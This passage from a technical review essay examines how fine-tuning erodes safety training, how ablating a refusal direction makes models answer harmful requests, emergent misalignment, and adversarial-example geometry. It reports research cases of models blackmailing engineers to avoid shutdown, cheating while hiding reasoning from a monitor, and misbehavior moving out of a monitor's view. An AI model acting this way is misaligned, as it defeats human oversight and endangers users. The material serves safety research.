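Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least as fast as the fourth-power law early in training if the sensitive directions are few and steep, and the new task's curvature is coupled to them. They didn't measure that coupling in a real model because it takes too much computation. Instead, they measured how much the finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions in two small language models. The overlap was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful, but one dataset was an exception and the pattern didn't hold for LoRA. These results support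 the idea that the direction of a weight change matters, but they don't test the fourth-power law.

### The "narrow safety basin"

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in which a model's weights could move safely. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version and called the result the alignment direction. Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along this direction, but became unsafe after a short move along the direction produced by harmful fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call the safe region a narrow basin.

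The asymmetry fits the other evidence, but their explanation for it is less convincing. They note that the harmful direction is almost at right angles to the alignment direction, and conclude that movement at right angles is the main source of danger. But in billions of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. Both Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues could safely add a good deal of noise in such random directions.

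Yang and colleagues report cosines averaging 0.0006 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, where zero means a right angle. They take the smaller figure as a sign of special structure, but their random baseline is doubtful. For 7 billion independent weights, a random cosine should typically be about 0.00001, roughly 700 times smaller than the one they report.

The method penalizes any part of a weight change that departs from the alignment direction, and it works in practice. When 10% of 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy on the new task. When 20% were harmful, it reduced that share from 46.8% to 6.0%. Part of the benefit may come from limiting how far the weights move, since the penalty covers most of the directions in which they can move.

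### Training with noise and the guarantee it gives

A developer could try to widen the stability region during training. Chen and colleagues propose adding fresh random noise to the weights at each step, computing the update for the noisy network, and applying it to the noise-free weights. This minimizes the average error across nearby weight settings instead of the error at a single setting.

The method was tested on a model with 127 million weights, using noise at scale 0.01 during training. Adding noise at scale 0.035 to the trained model raised its error from 3.11 to only 3.52, compared with a rise from 3.05 to 7.41 for an ordinarily trained model. The method also reduced forgetting. The fine-tuning change of length 1.1 that had raised the ordinary model's error to 4.90 raised this model's error to 3.37. Another method, which trains against near-worst-case changes, did slightly better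 at that distance but worse at longer ones, and it needs twice the computation per step.

None of these tests measured refusal, and the model was tiny by current standards. Guo and colleagues tested refusal with a related method that favors flat regions during fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, the method cut the rate of harmful answers from 75% to 63% for Llama and from 64% to 33% for Qwen.

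The noise proposal also comes with a mathematical guarantee, known as randomized smoothing. Suppose a model passes a test with probability p when its weights carry random noise of scale σ. If someone then changes the weights by a total length r, in any direction,

new pass rate under noise ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable falls less than z standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The bound holds for both deliberate attacks and accidental changes, but only if the model runs with noise in its weights.

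The guaranteed pass rate drops to 50% at r = σΦ⁻¹(p), the usual definition of the certified radius. With σ = 0.01 and p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.023. The noise has a typical length of 0.01 × √(7.6 billion), or about 870, roughly 37,000 times the radius. The distances Chen and colleagues measured for actual fine-tuning fall between these two lengths.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
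|---|---|
| Certified radius for σ = 0.01 and p = 99% | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench examples | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, smaller steps | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, larger steps | 3.1 |
| Developer's long-context version | 152 |
| Typical random noise at scale 0.01 | 870 |

Even the shortest fine-tuning run moved the weights three times as far as the guarantee covers. For the guarantee to cover the longer Alpaca run, the model would have to pass 99% of the time with noise of scale 1.35 added to its weights, but Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was already zero at a scale of 0.006.

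A better proof can't close this gap using noise tests alone. Suppose a model fails as soon as its weights move more than 0.023 in one particular direction, but no other change affects it. Noise of length 870 spreads over 7.6 billion directions and typically moves the weights by only 0.01 in that direction. The model would pass 99% of noise tests, but an attacker could break it with a change of length 0.024. Adding more weights makes the noise longer but doesn't change the distance at which the model fails.

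### Do fragile weights imply fragile inputs?

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model with fragile weights must also be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their argument concerns the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. If x is the input and W holds the layer's weights, the rest of the network sees only Wx. Changing the weights by δ_W has the same effect on that input as changing the input by δ_x whenever

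Wδ_x = δ_W x

If inputs can be arbitrary blends of tokens, the embedding layer can produce any list of numbers, so some δ_x always satisfies this equation. If a small change to W ruins the answer to a prompt, a matching change to the input ruins it too.

This is correct, but the equation covers only the first layer. A model's most fragile weights may lie in a later layer, as the experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest for refusal. The matching input may also be a blend of tokens that no user can type. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for inputs covers only a small share of token swaps, such as "hi" with and without a space before it.

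The reverse inference, that a model is harder to jailbreak if its behavior withstands changes to its weights, is also weak. Four of the six jailbreak prompts that Peng and colleagues tested on Llama 2 worked, even though the model's refusals withstood a good deal of random noise in its weights.

Small random changes to the weights made these attacks fail much more often, apparently because the attack prompts, unlike the model's ordinary refusals, were tuned to its exact weights. Peng and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights before each answer as a simple defense, but warn that an attacker could then design prompts that work on many noisy copies at once.

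## How many dimensions does a trained disposition occupy?

Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 extra refusals gave it only modest protection against brief fine-tuning, which suggests that the refusals imposed far fewer than 10,000 independent constraints. More direct studies have found that a handful of directions in activation space can switch refusal on or off, and that a little narrow training can shift many traits at once. But a search for directions that matter only to safety found none. Nobody knows how many dimensions a model's whole character takes up.

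### A switch for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chatbot refuses. To find it, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

After scaling r to length 1, they can remove it from an activation x by subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

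new x = x − (r·x)r

Removing the direction r from the model's activations at every layer makes the model answer many harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Adding a large enough multiple of r at one layer makes it refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, the edit changes only one of the 4,096 dimensions at each layer.

Refusal as a whole is not one-dimensional, because the model needs many of its weights to recognize a harmful request. The refusal direction carries the result of that recognition, so an attacker who can remove this one direction can stop the model from refusing without changing how it recognizes harmful requests.

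### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more than one such direction. They used gradient descent, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions with three properties. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

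They then searched for whole cones of directions that work. A cone contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are at right angles to one another and k is the cone's dimension. The team tested 256 random directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as k grew, though larger models coped better. The largest Qwen2.5 model in this comparison has 5,120 activation dimensions per layer, so five is still a tiny fraction of the space.

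A higher-dimensional cone does not necessarily make refusal more robust. Removing a single direction in the cone can be enough to make the model comply, so extra dimensions give an attacker more directions to target.

Directions at right angles to each other also aren't necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second one at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions roughly passed, but each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, but it took four to exceed the effect of removing the original single direction. This is evidence of redundancy among a few mechanisms rather than thousands.

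### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chatbots refuse requests for many reasons besides safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, replies to incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the directions are identical.

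Suppose every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5. One shared direction would then account for 55% of their combined squared length, and ten others would split the rest. Random noise in the activations would tend to shift all 11 together, so by the effective-number formula, averaging over them would reduce the noise only about as much as averaging over two independent directions (11 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.8).

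Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In nearly every case, the model then refused most requests, whether harmful or not. The style of refusal varied, with one direction making the model stress that it wasn't human and another producing short expressions of confusion. They conclude that all 11 directions act as a single control knob. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because at the strengths used for the main results, most refusal rates were close to 100%, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. Qwen's direction for incomplete requests was also an exception, leaving its refusal rate unchanged at about 50%.

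Removing directions was more informative. The table shows the share of rightly declined requests that the model stopped declining after the removal.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Refusals to help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mistaken refusals of harmless requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
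| Replies to incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row is also a single direction, which the team computed from prompts of every kind. Gemma kept refusing when the team removed any one specialized direction, but it mostly stopped when they removed what the 11 kinds share. Larger models may have more redundancy, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion weights or more.

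### No subspace for safety alone

If some directions in weight space affected safety and little else, a developer could fine-tune a model freely and then delete the part of the weight change along those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

They subtracted the weights of each base model, which had only been pre-trained, from those of its aligned version. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in a matrix and ranks them by how much of the change lies along each. The top-ranked directions formed a candidate "safety subspace". They also built candidates from models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

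Next they fine-tuned the models on math problems, harmful answers or a mixture, and kept or deleted the part of the weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture with 20% harmful data, for example, raised its math accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Keeping the top directions preserved more of the harm than keeping the same number of random directions, but it also preserved more of the gain in math. Deleting the top directions reduced the harm only by also removing a comparable part of the math gain.

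Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap:

overlap = sum of squared cosines between the two sets of directions ÷ number of directions in the smaller set

The overlap is 1 if one set's subspace contains the other's and 0 if they are at right angles. The largest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and math fine-tuning. If safety had a dedicated subspace, the overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning should have been especially large, because they push safety in opposite directions. In activation space, two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with a set of math problems.

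This is compatible with the discovery of a refusal direction because the two methods measure different things. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, while subtracting one group's average from another's finds the difference between them even if it is small. Suppose activations vary by about 10 units along each of 100 directions that all prompts share. Along one further direction, harmful prompts sit at +1 and harmless ones at −1. That direction accounts for only 0.01% of the squared length, so it would barely affect the overlap calculation, but a prompt's position along it would be enough to tell whether the prompt was harmful.

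Some evidence suggests that real models behave like this. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, cites an experiment in which four components accounting for about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly all of the effect of preference training. A few components can therefore control a disposition even if no part of the network is used only for that disposition.

The weight-space result conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, who penalized departures from an alignment direction during training and reduced harmful answers with no loss of accuracy on the new task. The two teams used different tasks and different methods. A model penalized during training can still find another way to learn the task, but it has no such chance when part of a finished weight change is deleted.

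### Narrow training, broad changes

Fine-tuning can also reveal how many dimensions a disposition has, because traits that always change together count as one dimension. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes another case, in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states.

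Some of these linked traits have identifiable directions in activation space. David Africa and Geoffrey Irving review this work in Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026). A team led by Runjin Chen extracted directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Another team, led by Miles Wang, found persona features shared by several emergently misaligned models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced such directions back through pre-training and found that they form early and still steer the finished model.

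Changing a model's character also takes very little data. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) used another AI model to generate 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with four possible reactions. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to pick a reaction typical of depression, and other copies to pick one typical of paranoia. The models output only a digit from 1 to 4 during training, but afterwards they gave more probability to negative or threatening words when completing open-ended sentences.

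Each digit carries at most 2 bits, so a thousand of them hold no more information than about 250 characters of plain text. That seems far too little to teach a model a new way of talking, so the training probably drew on associations the model already had. The depressed and paranoid models also responded differently from each other, which a single dimension of "negativity" wouldn't explain.

Milano and Marocco used LoRA with a rank of 16, so the change to each weight matrix can respond to only 16 independent directions in its input. This still allows changes along far more than 16 dimensions in weight space. In Llama 3 8B, a rank-16 change to all the matrices in every layer has about 42 million adjustable numbers, or 0.5% of the model's weights. The result shows that a restricted weight change is enough to shift a model's character, but it doesn't show how few dimensions are needed.

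### Why traits move together

Marks and colleagues explain these results with their persona selection model. To predict text written by many kinds of people, a language model has to learn how their traits go together, so it leaves pre-training able to imitate a wide range of characters, or personas. Further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

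Africa and Irving describe this as a Bayesian update, in which each character's probability is multiplied by its chance of producing the example. Here is an illustration with three characters and invented numbers:

| | Careful and honest | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of adding a security flaw unasked | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| Probability after one flawed program | 57% | 17% | 26% |
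| After two | 2% | 13% | 85% |
| After three | 0.03% | 3% | 97% |

None of the examples mentions harming people, but a malicious character is more likely to want to, so the model becomes more likely to say it wants to. If this explanation is right, the probabilities should hardly move when the user asks for flawed code, because all three characters would be about equally likely to supply it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which adding such a request to the training prompts prevented broad misalignment, even though the code was the same.

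If pre-training links honesty in one setting to honesty in others, a developer can improve many behaviors by training a few, but an attacker or an unlucky choice of training data can also damage many behaviors through the same links.

Ten harmful examples were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5's refusals, so fine-tuning evidently doesn't give old evidence the same weight as new. Taken literally, the Bayesian account predicts otherwise, and would support the argument that many constraints make a behavior stable. If each of 1,000 good examples were twice as likely to come from an honest character as from a malicious one, together they would multiply the odds of honesty by about 10³⁰¹, which ten bad examples could never outweigh. The persona selection model is better at predicting which traits will change together than how hard they are to change.

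It may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's character accounts for all of a model's behavior or the underlying network could have its own aims. If the network does have its own aims, fixing the character wouldn't be enough.

### How far good traits spread

Good behavior can spread from narrow training much as bad behavior does. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B they had trained only to be helpful. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of test requests. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples, which covered many types of harm for some copies and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. Even the worst of the narrowly trained copies gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a broad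 safety test. The narrowly trained copies also improved on types of harm excluded from their training data, though they remained less safe than the broadly trained ones.

Some of this could come from a general tendency to refuse, like the shared knob that Joad and colleagues describe. To check for a more specific effect, Del Pinal and colleagues based the safety examples on four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories (judging acts by their consequences, following duties and cultivating virtues), and the fourth told the model to defer to humans. They then asked each model whether it would endorse 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on the consequence-based principles agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, while models trained on the duty-based principles did the reverse. The results for deference were less clear. A single dimension from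 bad to good couldn't produce these differences. However, self-reports are a weak guide to how a model acts.

Africa and Irving summarize a larger result by Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), who mixed a small share of training on beneficial traits such as honesty into standard post-training. Scores improved on 44 of 53 alignment tests that differed from the training data. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The 53 tests surely aren't independent, because if good traits move together, their test scores do too. If the tests were independent coin tosses, 44 or more improvements would happen less than once in a million tries.

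What the training examples teach seems to matter a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that explaining the reasons behind guidelines to Anthropic's Claude models worked better than only showing them examples of compliance. Earlier tests had shown AI models blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits.

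This failure is consistent with the persona selection model. Suppose one character is honest everywhere, and another is honest only in situations that look like the test. Examples drawn from the test fit both equally well, so training on them can't favor the first over the second. Examples that give general reasons for honesty, or that cover very different situations, fit the first character better.

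Other evidence from the leading companies is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, between pre-training and post-training, on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behavior, the kind of document made little difference.

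In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey has a close view of how a leading company trains its models, so this assessment should carry considerable weight. It suggests that the broad effects in published experiments are real but hard to produce on demand. When a trait fails to spread, the model has in effect learned separate dispositions for separate contexts, which gives developers more dimensions to control.

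### A thousand dimensions, and the ones nobody watches

Africa and Irving hope that perhaps a thousand or so dimensions describe how a model's behaviors vary together. The figure is a guess that sets a research goal, and it lies between two extremes. Leading models have trillions of weights, and nobody could specify that many numbers correctly. If a single dimension ran from evil to good, developers would only have to set that one, but Africa and Irving doubt that character is so simple. Researchers could study a space of a thousand dimensions, and might find a point in it from which further training would lead to an aligned superintelligence.

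Their worry is that after developers set those thousand dimensions correctly, bad behavior will move into a different thousand. A simple model shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Let m be the amount of misbehavior and v the share of it that a monitor can see, so that

detected misbehavior = m × v

Both start at 1, and training reduces their product by gradient descent. If v changes as easily as m, they fall toward zero together. But if v changes four times as easily, it reaches zero while m is still 0.87. The monitor then detects nothing, although 87% of the misbehavior remains.

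Resolution's essay cites a 2025 case in which Baker and colleagues trained models against a monitor that read their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their reasoning but kept cheating. Africa and Irving recommend "gentle measurement", which means not training directly on the signals developers rely on to see what a model is doing.

They also doubt that the structure will stay the same as models improve. The dimensions a model learns in pre-training reflect how people behave, and a system far more capable than any person may vary in other ways. If so, a thousand settings that describe today's models well could miss what matters in later ones.

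### How many examples it takes to learn values

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI can learn human values only if they have few dimensions. The argument relies on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning someone's goals by watching how they act. It assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of k features of the situation. With probability 1 − δ, a learner can come within ε of the person's performance after watching

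m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2k/δ)

separate demonstrations. The discount factor γ sets how much later steps count, so that 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead and 0.99 to about 100. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps ahead | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 100 steps ahead | 120 million | 21 billion |

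These agree with the post's figures of 20 billion demonstrations for complex values and roughly 200 times fewer for simple ones (the exact ratio is 177). But the formula gives a number that is always enough, and fewer may be enough too, so it doesn't support the post's conclusion that a learner would need "at least 20 billion samples". For example, a billion demonstrations would keep the typical error in the 1,000 feature estimates within the limit that the formula guarantees. The time horizon matters about as much as the number of features, since cutting it from 100 steps to 10 reduces the formula's total a hundredfold.

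A commenter on the post objects that even if a model represents "elephant" with a single direction, that direction works only because the rest of the network already contains what the model knows about elephants. Sending that one number to an alien would not explain what an elephant is. A direction for goodness would likewise depend on what the model learned about good behavior in pre-training. A few numbers may therefore be enough to select a disposition that a model can already represent, even if describing it from scratch would take millions.

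## Do high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable?

High-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples easy to create, but nobody has proved that these examples are unavoidable for real images. Several theorems show that every classifier has adversarial examples if its data are spread widely enough through the input space. Photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, so a robust image classifier may still be possible.

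Most of this research uses images, which an attacker can alter by tiny amounts. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, a change people barely notice. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), an ordinary network classified 95% of the photographs correctly before such an attack and 0% after it.

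### Many tiny changes add up

One of the first explanations of adversarial examples, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015, is that networks behave too much like linear classifiers. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size and its weight vector has length 1, each weight has size 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight by 8/255 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change increases the classifier's output. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel, as in the earlier example with equal weights.

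chosen pattern: 3,072 × 0.018 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

random signs: √3,072 × 0.018 × 8/255 ≈ 0.03

If every number in an image were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the score would typically vary by about 0.29 from one image to the next. The chosen pattern shifts the score by six times that amount, while random signs shift it by about a tenth of that amount.

A 224 × 224 color photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. With the same limit on each number, the chosen pattern would shift a similar classifier's score by about 12, and random signs would still shift it by 0.03.

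The vulnerability depends on the weights as much as the dimension, though, because it comes from relying on many inputs at once. If a classifier put all its weight on a single input, an allowed attack could change its output by at most 0.03, however many other inputs the image had.

Real networks are also less linear than this explanation suggests. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the slope after each one. If the network were linear, the slope would never change and one large step would work equally well. The linear calculation also describes one classifier with particular weights, so it can't show that every classifier must be vulnerable.

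### Why a small error region is close to everything

In 2018, three teams tried to prove something more general, using a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, just as for a random disturbance. So when n is large, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the north pole.

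Suppose a classifier makes mistakes only in a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the unit sphere's surface. In n dimensions, the cap reaches down to a height of about 2.33/√n above the equator. With 3,072 dimensions, this height is about 0.04, so a typical point is only about 0.04 from a mistake, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. An error region of the same size but any other shape would be even closer to the rest of the sphere on average.

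| Dimensions | Average distance to an error, 1% error rate | Average distance, one error in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.0060 | 0.012 |

Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only about doubles the distance.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this bound and tested it on an artificial task. They trained a network to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A search for mistakes still found some on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The same search found none when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

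The bound applies only to a classifier that makes some mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary was always an ellipsoid, which suits this task. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With one million, it got most of the boundary's 500 axes wrong but also made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, so a developer who relied on random tests couldn't have told the two networks apart.

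Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for mistakes. They considered any classifier that divides the sphere into categories, and any category that gets at most half of the surface. For a random point from that category,

chance that the point is misclassified or lies within r of a different answer ≥ 1 − 0.63 × V × e^(−(n−1)r²/2)

Here r is a distance along the surface, and V measures how tightly the category's data cluster. V is the data's highest density divided by the density they would have if spread evenly over the whole sphere. Data spread evenly over half the sphere have V = 2. With n = 3,072, at least 97% of such points are misclassified or lie within 0.05 of a point that gets a different answer, even if the classifier is perfect.

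*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the sphere with a model of how images arise. It assumes that a smooth generator turns d random numbers into an image, with each number controlling something like lighting or pose. If moving the random numbers by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L, and no category covers more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. When images are scaled so that their typical length is √d, the same as for the random numbers, the attacker needs a change of at most 2L/√d relative to the image's length. The number of pixels doesn't appear in this bound. With L = 1, the bound is 20% for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

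### Photographs do not fill the space

These theorems assume that data spread through the space, and this assumption is their weak point. In the formula from Shafahi and colleagues, V multiplies the term that the theorem needs to be small. With 3,072 dimensions and r = 0.1, the guarantee disappears once V exceeds about 7 million. Shrinking a 3,072-dimensional box by just 1% along every side makes whatever it contains about 26 trillion times denser, so even mild clustering in every direction makes the theorem useless. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere theorem as a fact about how volume concentrates, and suggests that real data may lie closer to a structured surface than to an evenly filled sphere.

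Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turned this objection into a theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the data in at least one category lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. Such clustering doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, since two categories might cluster in the same place. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

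One of their examples uses the same high-dimensional sphere as the pessimistic theorems. Category 1 clusters so strongly around a chosen point P that its points' distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Category 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly, so nearly all of it is about a quarter-turn away from P. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the two categories. A change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of category 1 across the cut, whether the sphere has 500 dimensions or a million.

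Pal and colleagues cite human vision as evidence that robust classifiers for photographs can exist, since the tiny changes that fool networks rarely fool people. Their theorem doesn't show how to find such a classifier, or whether gradient descent would find one.

Measurements also suggest that real networks are far less robust than geometry allows. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 random numbers as input to imitate CIFAR-10. Their theorem implies that, for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of the image's length is enough to alter the answer on a quarter of images. For two ordinary networks, a change of about 0.02% was enough, which is 500 times smaller. The true limit may be below 10%, because they think their estimate of the generator's smoothness is too cautious, but it would have to be far lower to explain why these networks are so fragile.

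Gilmer and colleagues found a smaller gap on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits had mistakes at an average distance of 1.3. The team also constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of digits and was 6.6 away on average, so the error rate alone doesn't force mistakes to be as close as the network's were.

### Does higher resolution make images easier to attack?

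Increasing the dimension of an image does not by itself make it more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that the best possible classifier does exactly as well as before if the attacker's change is measured relative to the length of the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. Doubling the width and height doubles both that length and the length of the change an attacker needs.

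Ordinary training did much worse on the enlarged digits. Against networks trained to resist attacks, attackers needed a change about twice as long for each doubling, as the theorem predicts. The extra vulnerability therefore came from the training method, because the task allowed a better classifier. CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to 56 × 56, although the two have similar numbers of inputs (3,072 and 3,136), which suggests that the variety of the images matters more than their size.

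Unlike enlarged digits, however, real high-resolution photographs contain new detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank three collections of detailed images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks on them. They confirmed that real categories break the theorems' main assumption. At a width of 96 pixels, a typical category of seed photographs fitted in a box that filled only about one part in 10³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the space's volume. This figure is rough because the team had to add many altered copies of each photograph to calculate it.

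Even so, attacks got easier as resolution rose. The team measured the average squared change per number in the image that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of images. As image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this change fell about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the program that made each image. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a slightly larger change, and the difference shrank with resolution.

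Whether this counts as greater vulnerability depends on how the change is measured. An image 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many numbers as one 64 pixels on a side, so the total length of the change for food photographs rose, from about 2.0 to 5.2. It would have risen to about 12 if resolution made no difference, as in the theorem about enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the shortfall comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The digit experiment makes network design at least a plausible explanation.

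### Useful features that are easy to disturb

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples come from features that help a network classify images but that tiny changes to the pixels can reverse. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, describes one of their experiments. Suppose researchers slightly alter photographs of birds until a network calls them bicycles, label them "bicycle", and do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. The resulting images look mislabeled to a person, but a new network trained only on them does well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles. The invisible alterations must therefore contain real information about the categories.

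A calculation shows why a network with many inputs would rely on such features. Suppose each of 3,072 numbers is on average 0.02 above a midpoint for birds and 0.02 below it for bicycles, and otherwise varies independently by about 0.3. Classifying by one number alone is right 53% of the time, while classifying by the sum of all 3,072 is right 99.99% of the time. But an attacker who lowers every number by 8/255, or 0.031, moves the average for birds from 0.02 above the midpoint to 0.011 below it, and accuracy on birds falls to about 2%. Random changes of the same size would hardly affect accuracy.

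The many-constraints argument fails here even in its most favorable case, where the classifier has thousands of supporting hints that are independent under random noise. In a repetition code, the attacker can flip only some of the copies, but here the attacker can nudge every hint at once, and each hint is weaker than the nudge. High dimension makes it worthwhile to rely on so many weak hints, but a classifier doesn't have to use them. One that ignored every hint smaller than 0.031 would resist this attack but lose some accuracy.

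The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same data would learn the same features. Random flaws would be unlikely to match across networks. Another possible explanation comes from Fawzi and colleagues, who proved that, under their assumptions about the generator, any two accurate classifiers must share adversarial examples.

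### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues shifted attention from the dimension of the data to the dimension of what a network accepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category as the set of all inputs that it assigns to the category with high confidence:

perceptual manifold for "cat" = all images x for which p(cat | x) > 0.9

Most images in this set look nothing like cats. The team sampled the set by starting with random noise and calculating how to change each pixel to raise the network's confidence in "cat". They took a small step in that direction, reset any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1, and repeated the process until confidence passed 90%. They collected up to a million samples for each category.

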